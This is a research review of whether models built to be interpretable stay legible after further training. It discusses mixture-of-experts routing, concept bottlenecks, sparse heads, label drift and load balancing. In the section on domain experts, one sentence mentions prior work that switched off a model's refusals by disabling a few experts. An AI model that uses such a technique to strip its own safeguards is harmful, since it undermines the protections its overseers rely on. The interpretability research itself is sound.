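# Do models built to be interpretable stay legible after further training?

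## What does it mean to build a model to be interpretable, and why might later training undo it?

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error of its outputs with a formula called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. This procedure does not require the quantities computed between input and output to mean anything to a person. Some researchers therefore make networks interpretable by design, constraining them in advance so that people can read parts of them. They split a layer into sub-networks that handle different inputs, force the prediction through a layer of units with names such as "bone spur", or let each output depend on only a few of the quantities before it.

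The owners of a model built to be interpretable often train it further, on new data or for new tasks. A part of the network is legible when it still does what its label describes and a person can check that it does. The goal of the later training usually doesn't involve the labels, so it is an open question whether the parts stay legible.

### Explaining a network, or building one to be read

The alternative is to explain a finished network with a separate tool. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against relying on such explanations. An explanation in this sense is a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the explanation must be imperfect, and one that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. Even when two models agree on their outputs, they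 can compute them from different information. For example, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-offending, and their model depended on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin's remedy is a model "constrained in model form", whose own workings serve as the explanation. Further training can undermine this remedy, because the retrained model can give the same outputs but compute them differently.

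The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a design as intrinsically interpretable if the model computes its output through its readable components, so that changing one of them changes the output. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a concept off a network's internal activity, fails this test because overwriting its reading doesn't change the network's answer.

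The difference between building a model to be interpretable and interpreting it after training is smaller than it sounds. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) writes out a sparse probe and a layer of named concepts as matrix operations and finds the two identical. They differ in the loss, which ties the named layer to human annotations from the start. If later training drops that part of the loss, the units stay in the computation, but nothing ties them to their names. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues treat interpretability as a spectrum for the related reason that current designs make a network easier to analyze but not fully understandable.

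### The designs

A mixture-of-experts layer (MoE) consists of several sub-networks, the experts E₁ to Eₙ, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or a fragment of one). In the version that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues introduced in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), the router holds one row of weights per expert and uses it to compute a score for that expert from the token's vector x. It keeps the k highest scores and converts them into positive weights gᵢ(x) that add up to 1. The output of the layer is

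y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), with the sum running over the k chosen experts.

Shazeer and colleagues built the layer to save computation. An expert with weight zero doesn't have to run, so their models could hold thousands of experts and up to 137 billion parameters while running only a handful of experts per token. They also observed that experts tended to specialize by syntax and meaning, though the formula doesn't require this. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, builders of standard MoE models tune the routing to balance the load among experts rather than to make the routing meaningful. Most MoE models are therefore interpretable by design only in a weak sense. A few recent ones, such as MONET, are designed specifically for interpretability, with very many tiny experts that their builders hope will each represent one feature.

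A concept bottleneck makes the readable part explicit. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote the model as ŷ = f(g(x)), or x → c → y. The function g maps an input x, say an X-ray of a knee, to a list c of concepts that people have chosen and named. The function f, the head, maps the concepts to the prediction and has no other access to the image. Their knee model goes through ten clinical concepts to reach an arthritis grade, and their bird model goes through 112 attributes, such as wing color, to reach one of 200 species. They trained the two functions separately, or one after the other, or jointly by minimizing

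task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the concept loss measures how far each unit is from the human annotation for the concept in its name. As λ goes to zero, the joint model turns into an ordinary network that happens to have a narrow layer. With λ above zero the price in accuracy was small. The joint knee model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441), and the joint bird model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs against 17.5%.

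The bottleneck also allows a direct check called an intervention, in which a user sets a concept's value by hand and sees whether the output changes as the concept's meaning implies. The check can fail because of concept leakage, where a concept's value carries information about the answer that its name does not cover. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that a head that relies on this information undermines both the interpretation of the concepts and the effect of interventions. Concept bottlenecks have since been used in language models, and Steerling-8B is the largest public example, according to Barbiero.

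The sparse head simplifies only the last step of a network. In most classifiers that step is linear, and the score for a class is a weighted sum β·z + β₀ of all the features z that the network has computed. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features of a trained network and refitted the weights β with an added penalty,

λ [ ½(1 − α) Σ βⱼ² + α Σ |βⱼ| ],

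whose second term drives most weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, an accurate head needed only about 20 features per class instead of 2,048. The sparse head they chose for further study scored 72.2%, and the dense one 74.0%. They then showed people five features that the head used for an unnamed class and asked which of three photographs the model would rate highest for it. People chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse head and 36% with the dense one, where guessing gives 33%. The features themselves had no names. People saw pictures that separate tools had produced for each feature, so the design makes the head readable and leaves its inputs to explanation after the fact.

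In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) extended sparsity to an entire transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The part of one model that closes a string in Python code has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the right kind to the end of the string. Across a set of simple tasks, such circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same training loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

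### What later training changes

Downstream optimization is any training that comes after a model's original training. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, changing the weights to lower the loss on them. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs with a reward and changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Distillation leaves the original model, the teacher, unchanged and trains another model, the student, until its outputs resemble the teacher's. Adversarial training alters inputs to cause errors and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. In their plain forms, the objectives of all four methods measure only a model's outputs, not its experts, concepts or connections, unless someone adds a term for those.

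### Structure, role and label

Further training can affect a readable part in separate ways, so it helps to distinguish the part's structure, role and label. The structure is the built-in constraint, such as "six experts per token". The role is what the part computes, and the label is the name people give it.

| Design | Structure | Role | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | The router picks k experts per token | What an expert does with the tokens it receives | "Python expert"; people add it after watching the routing |
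| Concept bottleneck | The head receives only the concept units | What a unit responds to | "Bone spur"; builders fix it before training |
| Sparse head | Each class score uses few features | What a feature responds to | A description that people infer from pictures |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Nearly all weights are zero | What a unit or connection computes | "Quote detector"; people add it after inspection |

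Suppose a router picks six experts out of 64 for each token. After fine-tuning it still picks six, because that number is set in the code and doesn't depend on the weights. But fine-tuning changes the weights inside the experts, and the expert that used to process Python may now process mostly legal text. Labeling it the Python expert would then be wrong, and counting the active experts wouldn't reveal the change.

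Other structures are easier to lose. When Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse transformer, each update can change every weight, and they then restore the sparsity by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Because the training procedure enforces the sparsity, fine-tuning without that step will make zero weights nonzero, even if the circuits keep doing much the same thing for a while.

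A model can also keep its interpretable structure without being interpretable. Barez and colleagues describe SoLU, an activation function that makes the neurons of a layer compete so that strong ones suppress weak ones. More neurons became monosemantic, responding to a single concept. But the suppressed neurons remained polysemantic, carrying several unrelated concepts at low strength, and a later normalization step could amplify them again. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reports a comparable failure in concept bottlenecks, where every prediction passed through the named concepts but the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. That finding rests on the kind of after-the-fact tools that Rudin distrusts, so it is weaker evidence than a failed intervention would be. Later training did not cause either failure, so measuring the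 damage from fine-tuning requires first establishing that the labels were right beforehand.

### Why the task loss does not protect labels

A small bottleneck might have one unit for "bone spur" and one for "normal joint space", with a linear head that scores the severity of arthritis. If the units have values 0.9 and 0.2 for one knee, and the head's weights are 2 and −1, the score is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6. If the first unit instead carries the sum of both concepts, its value becomes 1.1, and changing the head's weights to 2 and −3 gives the same score, 2 × 1.1 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.6.

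The same holds for every input and for many other mixtures. The score is wᵀc, where c is the vector of concepts and w is the vector of weights. Let A be any invertible matrix, that is, any linear mixing of the concepts that can be undone. Replacing c with Ac and w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw leaves the score unchanged, because wᵀA⁻¹Ac = wᵀc. In the example, A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The task loss depends only on the scores, so it is the same for both models, and minimizing it cannot favor the one whose units match their names.

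A person who reads the units would still be misled. Suppose a second knee has a healthy joint and no spur, with concept values of 0.1 and 0.8. Both models give it a score of −0.6, but in the mixed model the "bone spur" unit has a value of 0.9, the same value it had in the original model for the knee with a spur. Interventions would mislead them too. Setting the second unit to zero for the first knee raises the original model's score by 0.2 and the mixed model's by 0.6.

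*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves something close to the converse. It considers models that turn inner products into probabilities, including classifiers with a linear last layer, GPT-2 and GPT-3. If two such models give the same probabilities, their final representations can differ only by an invertible matrix, provided that the outputs are varied enough. For a classifier with M features, that requires at least M + 1 classes. The bird model of Koh and colleagues, with 112 concepts and 200 species, has enough classes. A model that outputs a single number does not meet the requirement, and its representations can differ in more ways. In the knee example, units reading 0.8 and 0 also give 1.6 with the original weights, 2 and −1, so freezing the head would not keep the units matched to their labels.

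None of this proves that fine-tuning will make a bottleneck's units stop matching their names. If the bottleneck's labels are correct, the units match their names when fine-tuning starts, and the task loss does not push the weights from one model toward another with equal loss. But if new data or the randomness of training changes what a unit represents, and the head compensates, the task loss does nothing to reverse the change.

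Experiments show that a model trained only on a task loss may not learn the intended concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, trained several concept-based models to judge whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The intended concepts are the digits, but knowing whether each digit is odd or even is enough to get every answer right. With digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 unintended solutions that fit the task perfectly when the rule for combining concepts is fixed in advance, and about 100,000 when the model also learns the rule. The trained models scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on the task but below 0.5 on the concepts (on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1). These results depend heavily on the task. When the models had to give the sum itself, which allows no such shortcut,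 a bottleneck model trained without concept annotations scored 0.99 on the concepts. All these models started untrained, so the results are better evidence of what a task can determine than of how far a correctly labeled model would drift from its concepts.

### What narrows the freedom

Limiting a unit's range rules out some mixtures of concepts. Many bottlenecks pass each concept through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the detectors in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) output the probability that a concept is present. Such a unit cannot output 1.1, but it can output the average of the two concepts, 0.55, and a head with weights 4 and −3 then gives 1.6 again. In the classification models of Koh and colleagues, however, the heads of the sequential and joint versions use the raw values from before the sigmoid, which have no limits.

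Sparsity helps in a different way. If the head had used only the first concept, with weights 2 and 0, the same mixing would require weights 2 and −2. A penalty on nonzero weights would be larger for that mixture, and a fixed pattern of zeros would forbid it. But swapping two concepts together with their weights doesn't change the penalty, and a concept whose weight is zero can change its meaning freely because no output depends on it.

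The most direct protection is to keep the concept loss on during later training. Suppose this loss is the squared distance between units and annotations. For the first knee, with annotations 1 and 0, the original and mixed units have the same loss, 0.05. For the second, with annotations 0 and 1, the original units have a loss of 0.05 and the mixed ones 0.85. So the protection depends on annotated examples that distinguish the concepts, which somebody has to supply for the new data. It also does not extend to the head. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck on digit pairs that never had an even digit followed by an odd one. With every concept annotated, it scored 0.97 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.40 on the missing kind. When they also supervised the rule for combining concepts, the score on the missing kind rose to 0.97.

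A small learning rate, which means smaller training steps, keeps a model close to its starting point during a short fine-tuning run. But it slows all changes equally and does not specifically protect the labels, so over a long enough run the model can change as much as it would with a larger learning rate.

Experts can be rearranged in fewer ways than concepts without changing the model's output. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) show in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that renumbering a layer's experts along with their router rows leaves the output unchanged, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. Adding the same vector to every router row also changes nothing, since only the differences between scores count. Under certain conditions on the weights and the experts, these are the only symmetries of the routing, so experts can't be blended by an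 arbitrary matrix the way concepts can.

Renumbering the experts leaves each one's role intact but makes the labels wrong. The Python expert still exists under another number, and a person can restore the labels by checking what each expert does. Bortolotti and colleagues allow for this in their definition of intended semantics. It accepts concepts in any order, and any reversible recoding of each concept, as long as the head undoes both changes. Fine-tuning changes existing experts in small steps, so it seems unlikely to renumber them on a large scale. Renumbering is a bigger problem when comparing two separately trained models or copying labels from a teacher to a student.

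In the analysis by Tran and colleagues, the output also places no constraint on how an expert would respond to tokens the router never sends it, and relabeling cannot fix this. If fine-tuning shifts the routing, experts may receive tokens their earlier training may never have shaped them to handle, and labels that people derived from the old tokens can't be relied on to describe what the experts do with the new ones.

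## What do experts specialize in before any fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can erase an expert's role only if the expert had one. The "Python expert" in the earlier example was invented, but researchers have looked for real ones in open MoE models. They disagree about whether a short label can describe what an expert does. They also rarely studied models straight after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Several of the models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had already gone through instruction tuning or similar training before release. The findings therefore describe what experts do before any further training, but not always what they did straight after pretraining.

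### The first reports

The developers of three early models reported three different patterns. Mixtral, from 2024, has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 of them for each token. Its developers compared texts on different topics and wrote, "we do not observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts" (quoted in Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*). A likely reason is that Mixtral's experts began as copies of the layers of a trained dense model, which has no experts (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*).

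The OpenMoE paper reports that routing depended on the token and hardly on its context, so a word would go to the same experts in a recipe and in a program. Wang and colleagues got a different result when they ran the word "apple" through gpt-oss-20b in everyday text and in code. The first layer used largely the same experts for "apple" in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Wang and colleagues attribute OpenMoE's pattern to too little training.

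OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts per token, gave the most encouraging result. Its developers found that texts from different domains activated markedly different sets of experts. All three reports rely on counts of which tokens go to which experts, which don't show what an expert does with a token.

### Neurons inside the experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked inside the experts. An expert's neurons are the numbers it computes from a token before mixing them into its output. Herbst and colleagues asked how many neurons it takes to recognize a concept, using a method called k-sparse probing:

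1. Collect 5,000 tokens for a concept such as "part of a code comment", half of which fit it.
2. For each neuron j, compute aⱼ, the absolute difference between its average activation on the tokens that fit and on those that don't.
3. Keep only the k neurons with the largest aⱼ, and train a linear classifier on them to recognize the concept, using three quarters of the tokens.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining quarter and compute its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

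If the classifier does well with one neuron (k = 1), that neuron tracks the concept, but if it needs 32 or 64, the concept is spread across many neurons. Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts (parts of speech, LaTeX elements, elements of code and surface features of text) on six MoE and six dense models. For each concept, they reported results from the best layer of each dense model and the best expert of each MoE model.

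The MoE models did better, and the gap was largest at k = 1, where the MoE scores were often nearly perfect. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B even though the dense model uses seven times as many parameters on each token. Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which runs 25% of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% (8 of 128). Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

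### Does the comparison favor MoE models?

Choosing the best result out of many raises the score by luck alone, and the procedure has far more results to choose from in an MoE model. The procedure also tests each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so each test uses fewer tokens. Both effects grow with sparsity. The last column of the table shows how large they could be, assuming that every layer or expert recognizes a concept with a true accuracy of 80%, that the router spreads the 5,000 tokens evenly, and that errors are independent.

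| Model | Share of experts active | Layers or experts searched | Test tokens for each | Best measured accuracy if the true value is always 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 | about 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | about 310 | about 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | about 160 | about 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | about 80 | about 95% |

So a trend toward cleaner neurons in sparser models would appear even if all the neurons were equally clean. Real experts are not all equally good at a given concept, so the table overstates the effect. Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, with no third set for choosing the winner, so some of this inflation probably enters their scores. But it can't explain everything, because luck would raise the score of a classifier with a true accuracy of 50% to only about 70% in the Qwen3 model,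 and MoE models reached near-perfect scores on concepts that dense models missed.

Restricting the test to routed tokens may also inflate the scores. Herbst and colleagues balanced their examples before discarding the tokens that an expert never receives. If 90% of the tokens left for one expert fit the concept, labeling every token a match gives an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. Unless they rebalanced the examples afterwards, a high score may reflect the router's sorting more than the neuron's selectivity.

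*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports a direct check that supports the same conclusion. The neurons of two MoE models looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to their experts. They looked almost as selective within groups of the same tokens formed by k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that doesn't use the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in these models therefore comes from sorting the tokens, so the neurons' labels, like those of whole experts, could become wrong if the routing shifts.

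### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then labeled entire experts. An expert can receive a token and still output almost nothing, so they ranked text snippets by gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the size of what expert i adds to the model's internal state. A language model read 20 of the top snippets for each expert, along with the words the expert promoted most, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to try to separate 10 more of the expert's top snippets from 10 snippets on which other experts were active. Most labels scored above 0.8.

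The labels mostly describe narrow operations. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and an expert in the ERNIE model continues phrases after "and" or "or". Some labels are closer to a domain, such as patent and legal text for one OLMoE expert. Herbst and colleagues therefore call experts fine-grained task specialists. To support this, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's promoted words departed from its layer's average. Experts in late layers looked much more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some of that gap comes from the measure, however, because splitting clusters into smaller ones can raise this kind of divergence but never lower it.

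Their causal test is more informative. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they generated sentences from the label alone, each with a word that should activate the expert and a word that the expert should then promote. In "the elephant in the room", for instance, the second "the" should activate the expert, which should then promote "room". In most cases, the labeled expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because OLMoE leaves any given expert out for 87.5% of tokens on average. But the contrast between the two sets of sentences shows that the labels predict something about what the experts do.

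Lasy and colleagues retested the labeling method under harder conditions. In the original test, half the examples were positive, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67. The retest used 15 positive and 85 negative examples per expert, which lowered that baseline to 0.26. It also used a stricter judge and drew positives from any text with a token routed to the expert, not only text where the expert was most strongly activated. The labels then scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a plain list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens. On OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

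Lasy and colleagues point out that the scores from the two tests are not directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that the labels fit an expert's strongest outputs and miss much of the rest of what it processes. For example, in one of the failures that Herbst and colleagues examined, an OLMoE expert completed "i.e." in 11 of the 20 snippets shown to the labeling model, which described it as an expert for abbreviations. The same expert also completed "jungle", "Answers", file paths and web addresses.

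### Routing follows the hidden states

Wang and colleagues approach the question from the router. A router is linear: its scores are Ph, where h is the token's vector at that layer, called its hidden state, and P is the matrix of router rows. Two tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores. Their Proposition 1 makes this precise:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖.

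The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. Π is a projection that keeps only the few directions in which the hidden states in the data are largest. The first term on the right multiplies the distance between the tokens in those directions by ‖PΠ‖, the most that the router can stretch any vector there. The second term covers the remaining directions and is small when the hidden states lie almost entirely in the main ones. The proof splits the difference between the hidden states into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality. If the router stretches vectors by a factor of at most 2 in the main directions, the tokens are 0.1 apart there, and the second term is 0.05, then the scores differ by at most 0.25.

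A difference of that size can still change which experts are chosen, because the router keeps only the top k. If the last expert selected scores 0.1 above the next one, a small shift can swap them.

Tokens with dissimilar hidden states can also use similar experts. Wang and colleagues call similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the bound shows only that they are sufficient. When they compared pairs of tokens from web text in five models, tokens with similar hidden states always had similar router scores, but so did some dissimilar tokens. This is expected because the router matrix has far fewer rows than the hidden state has entries (32 versus thousands in gpt-oss-20b), so most of the ways in which two hidden states can differ have no effect on any score. Developers also usually add a loss that balances the load across experts. Wang and colleagues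 prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this loss pushes the router to disregard whatever all tokens have in common.

The result explains how OLMoE can show domain patterns even though no expert is devoted to a domain. Mathematical text and ordinary web text have different hidden states on average, so they activate different experts. It also means fine-tuning can change the routing without changing the router, by changing the hidden states the router receives.

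Wang and colleagues then give three cases in which the routing is hard for a person to interpret. In the first, they took solutions by 60 models to 30 problems from a mathematics competition and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either, so two sets of 12 that share 9 have an overlap of 60%. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Repeated solutions to one problem by one model overlapped considerably more. Which model wrote a solution therefore mattered about as much as which problem it solved. This is evidence against experts that specialize in particular mathematical content. It is weaker evidence against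 experts that close brackets or continue phrases, because different writers format and phrase their solutions differently.

In the second case, Wang and colleagues gave a model called Ling-mini pairs of prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain language and in mathematical language. While reading the prompts, the model used nearly the same experts for both members of a pair. Once it began to answer, its expert use diverged sharply for some pairs and stayed similar for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen.

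In the third case, the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from the last two layers hardly affected the model's predictions on prompts but made its predictions on answers much worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the deep layers were already preparing the fixed opening of the model's reply, which is the same for every question. They did not see the effect in an ERNIE model without reasoning training, and it weakened in gpt-oss-20b when they removed the special formatting around the prompt. Herbst and colleagues, like Lasy and colleagues, label experts from text that the model only reads, so their labels may describe an expert poorly when the model is writing.

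### Several unrelated jobs per expert

Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert typically serves a collection of narrow, largely unrelated features. They call this superposed specialization. Text contains far more kinds of content than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several kinds, which needn't be related. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated kinds might even work better, because two kinds that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other.

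To test whether each expert specializes in a single subject, researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a short list of active features from a very large dictionary. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all its features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with 16.6 under random assignment. One expert, for example, responded to C preprocessor directives and also to spices and herbs.

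The experts were more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each. A threshold of one cluster is strict, though, since a medical expert with features for anatomy, diseases and surgery could easily occupy three of the 50 clusters. The selection rule may also scatter the features, because it assigns each one to at most one expert. If two experts both handle code, each keeps only some of the code features, and less relevant features fill the remaining places.

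Lasy and colleagues got better evidence by using the features to write descriptions of each expert. They gave a language model examples grouped by feature, with 45 features per expert, including cases where the feature was active but the router chose other experts. The descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for the one-sentence labels on the same test. Descriptions written from whole passages, without the features, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. A list of separate jobs therefore predicts routing better than a single theme, but still leaves a good deal unexplained.

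### The case for domain experts

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer their title's question with yes. They first mark the tokens in a set of questions to which the model's loss is most sensitive and call these domain-specific. Then they score each expert e for a domain D:

score(e) = P(e | D) × [P(specific | e) − P(common | e)].

An expert's score for a domain depends on how often it runs on the domain's questions and on how the shares of domain-specific and common tokens compare among those it receives. Tripling the routing weight of the expert with the highest mathematics score raised accuracy on a sample of exam questions in all ten MoE models tested, by 3% to 45%. Experts chosen using one exam also improved accuracy on another. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 79.5%.

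These are large effects, but they don't establish that the chosen experts specialize in the domain. Do and colleagues report no comparison with boosting a random expert. Their score can also rank an expert that almost never runs on mathematics above one that receives the usual mixture of tokens. If 30% of tokens count as specific, the first scores close to zero and the second scores −0.4 times its frequency. Their results on biology questions are also hard to reconcile with specialization. Without a boost, gpt-oss-20b answered 76.4% correctly. Boosting the top 5 experts lowered this to 73.6%, boosting the top 20 raised it to 78.7%, and cutting the weights of those 20 to a tenth gave 77.0%. If those experts held the model's knowledge of biology, cutting their weights should have lowered accuracy. The changes may instead affect how the model reasons, since in an example that Do and colleagues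 show, the boosted model stops circling through numerical guesses and reaches an answer.

### What the disagreement is about

Lasy and colleagues accept that experts can matter to a domain. They cite work in which other researchers removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, found experts that favor particular languages, and switched off refusals by disabling a few experts. But they argue that an expert can help process Spanish even if Spanish makes up a small fraction of its work. Wang and colleagues argue that a person can't predict or interpret the pattern of expert activation in detail, though they don't deny that it differs between domains.

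The papers disagree about how much of an expert's work one short label covers, which is a narrower dispute than their titles suggest. Herbst and colleagues can reply to the retest that an expert often adds little to the ordinary tokens where their labels fail, whereas Lasy and colleagues count every routed token equally. To decide between them, someone would have to disable an expert only on the tokens its label does not cover and measure how much worse the model predicts. If its predictions got only slightly worse, the label would capture the part of the expert's work that matters. This affects studies of fine-tuning because a "LaTeX bracket" expert that appears to start handling legal citations may have acquired a new role, or it may have handled them all along without anyone noticing.

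### Are ordinary neurons already clean?

Herbst and colleagues present clean neurons as an advantage of MoE models, but late in 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are mostly clean in dense models too. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata adds that dense and MoE models seem roughly similar, and stresses that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and on how weak an activation is included.

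Others reached compatible results with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an MoE model, have either one role or one that far outweighs the rest. Zeroing the weakest 92% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using that rise in loss as the limit, inneratom-ai tested 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore involve a great many neurons, even if each one is readable.

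*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The same neuron may still contribute to unrelated subjects at different moments. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. That counts as one function if the neuron is described by its output, but two if it is described by the texts that activate it.

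These results don't directly contradict the probing experiment. Cammarata starts from a neuron and asks how many jobs it has, whereas Herbst and colleagues start from a concept, such as "noun", and ask whether one neuron covers it. A dense model could have a hundred neurons that each respond to a different kind of noun. Each would have only one job by Cammarata's standard, but none would detect nouns well on its own.

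Clean neurons also don't guarantee that an expert has a single role. Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert can keep its features separate internally while the router sends it unrelated kinds of text. Each OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, enough for some to handle preprocessor directives and others to handle spices.

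## What do load balancing and expert collapse do to specialization?

When an MoE model is trained, its router can start sending nearly every token to a few experts and leave the rest unused, a failure called expert collapse. Developers usually prevent this by adding a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use. The penalty keeps all the experts in use, but they can still learn much the same thing, which researchers call expert homogenization. A label that fits one expert then fits the others too.

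### How collapse starts and why it continues

Suppose an untrained router happens to give expert 1 slightly higher scores than the others. It sends expert 1 more tokens, and because each token trains only the experts that process it, expert 1 improves faster. Using expert 1 now lowers the loss more than using the others, so training raises its scores further. Eventually, a few experts dominate the layer and the parameters of the rest are largely wasted (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Demons in the Detail*).

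The size of the initial advantage depends on how similar the tokens' hidden states are. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* that a random router sends tokens with similar hidden states to the same few experts and spreads tokens with diverse ones across experts.

Training does not correct the imbalance by itself, for a reason that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) derives. Let C be the loss on one token, y the layer's output, sⱼ the score of expert j and gⱼ its weight. If the router chose expert j, then

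∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇C · (Eⱼ(x) − y),

where ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Training therefore raises the expert's score if moving the output toward Eⱼ(x) would lower the loss. If the router did not choose the expert, the derivative is zero, because the layer never computed Eⱼ(x). A neglected expert might have done better, but nothing in the loss reflects that.

The same paper finds signs of this in finished models. On mathematical text, it compared the set of experts chosen in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 sampled sets of the same size. For the hardest tokens, the router's choice gave the next token of a correct solution an average probability of 40%, and the best alternative gave it 61%. Part of that gap comes from picking the best of 32 after the answer is known. But not all of it does, since retraining only the last router on such comparisons slightly improved the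 model's results on competition problems. An expert therefore doesn't always receive the tokens it would handle best.

### What the balancing loss measures

The usual load-balancing loss for a layer with n experts is

n × Σ fᵢp̄ᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of routing slots that go to expert i in a batch of tokens, and p̄ᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to expert i before it picks the top k. Developers multiply this by a small coefficient and add it to the language-modeling loss.

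With four experts and one chosen per token, if the router uses them evenly, every fᵢ and p̄ᵢ is 1/4, and the loss is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If the router sends every token to expert 1 with probability 1, the loss is 4 × (1 × 1) = 4. If the router evenly uses four experts that are exact copies of one another, the loss is 1, the same as for four perfect specialists with equal shares of the tokens.

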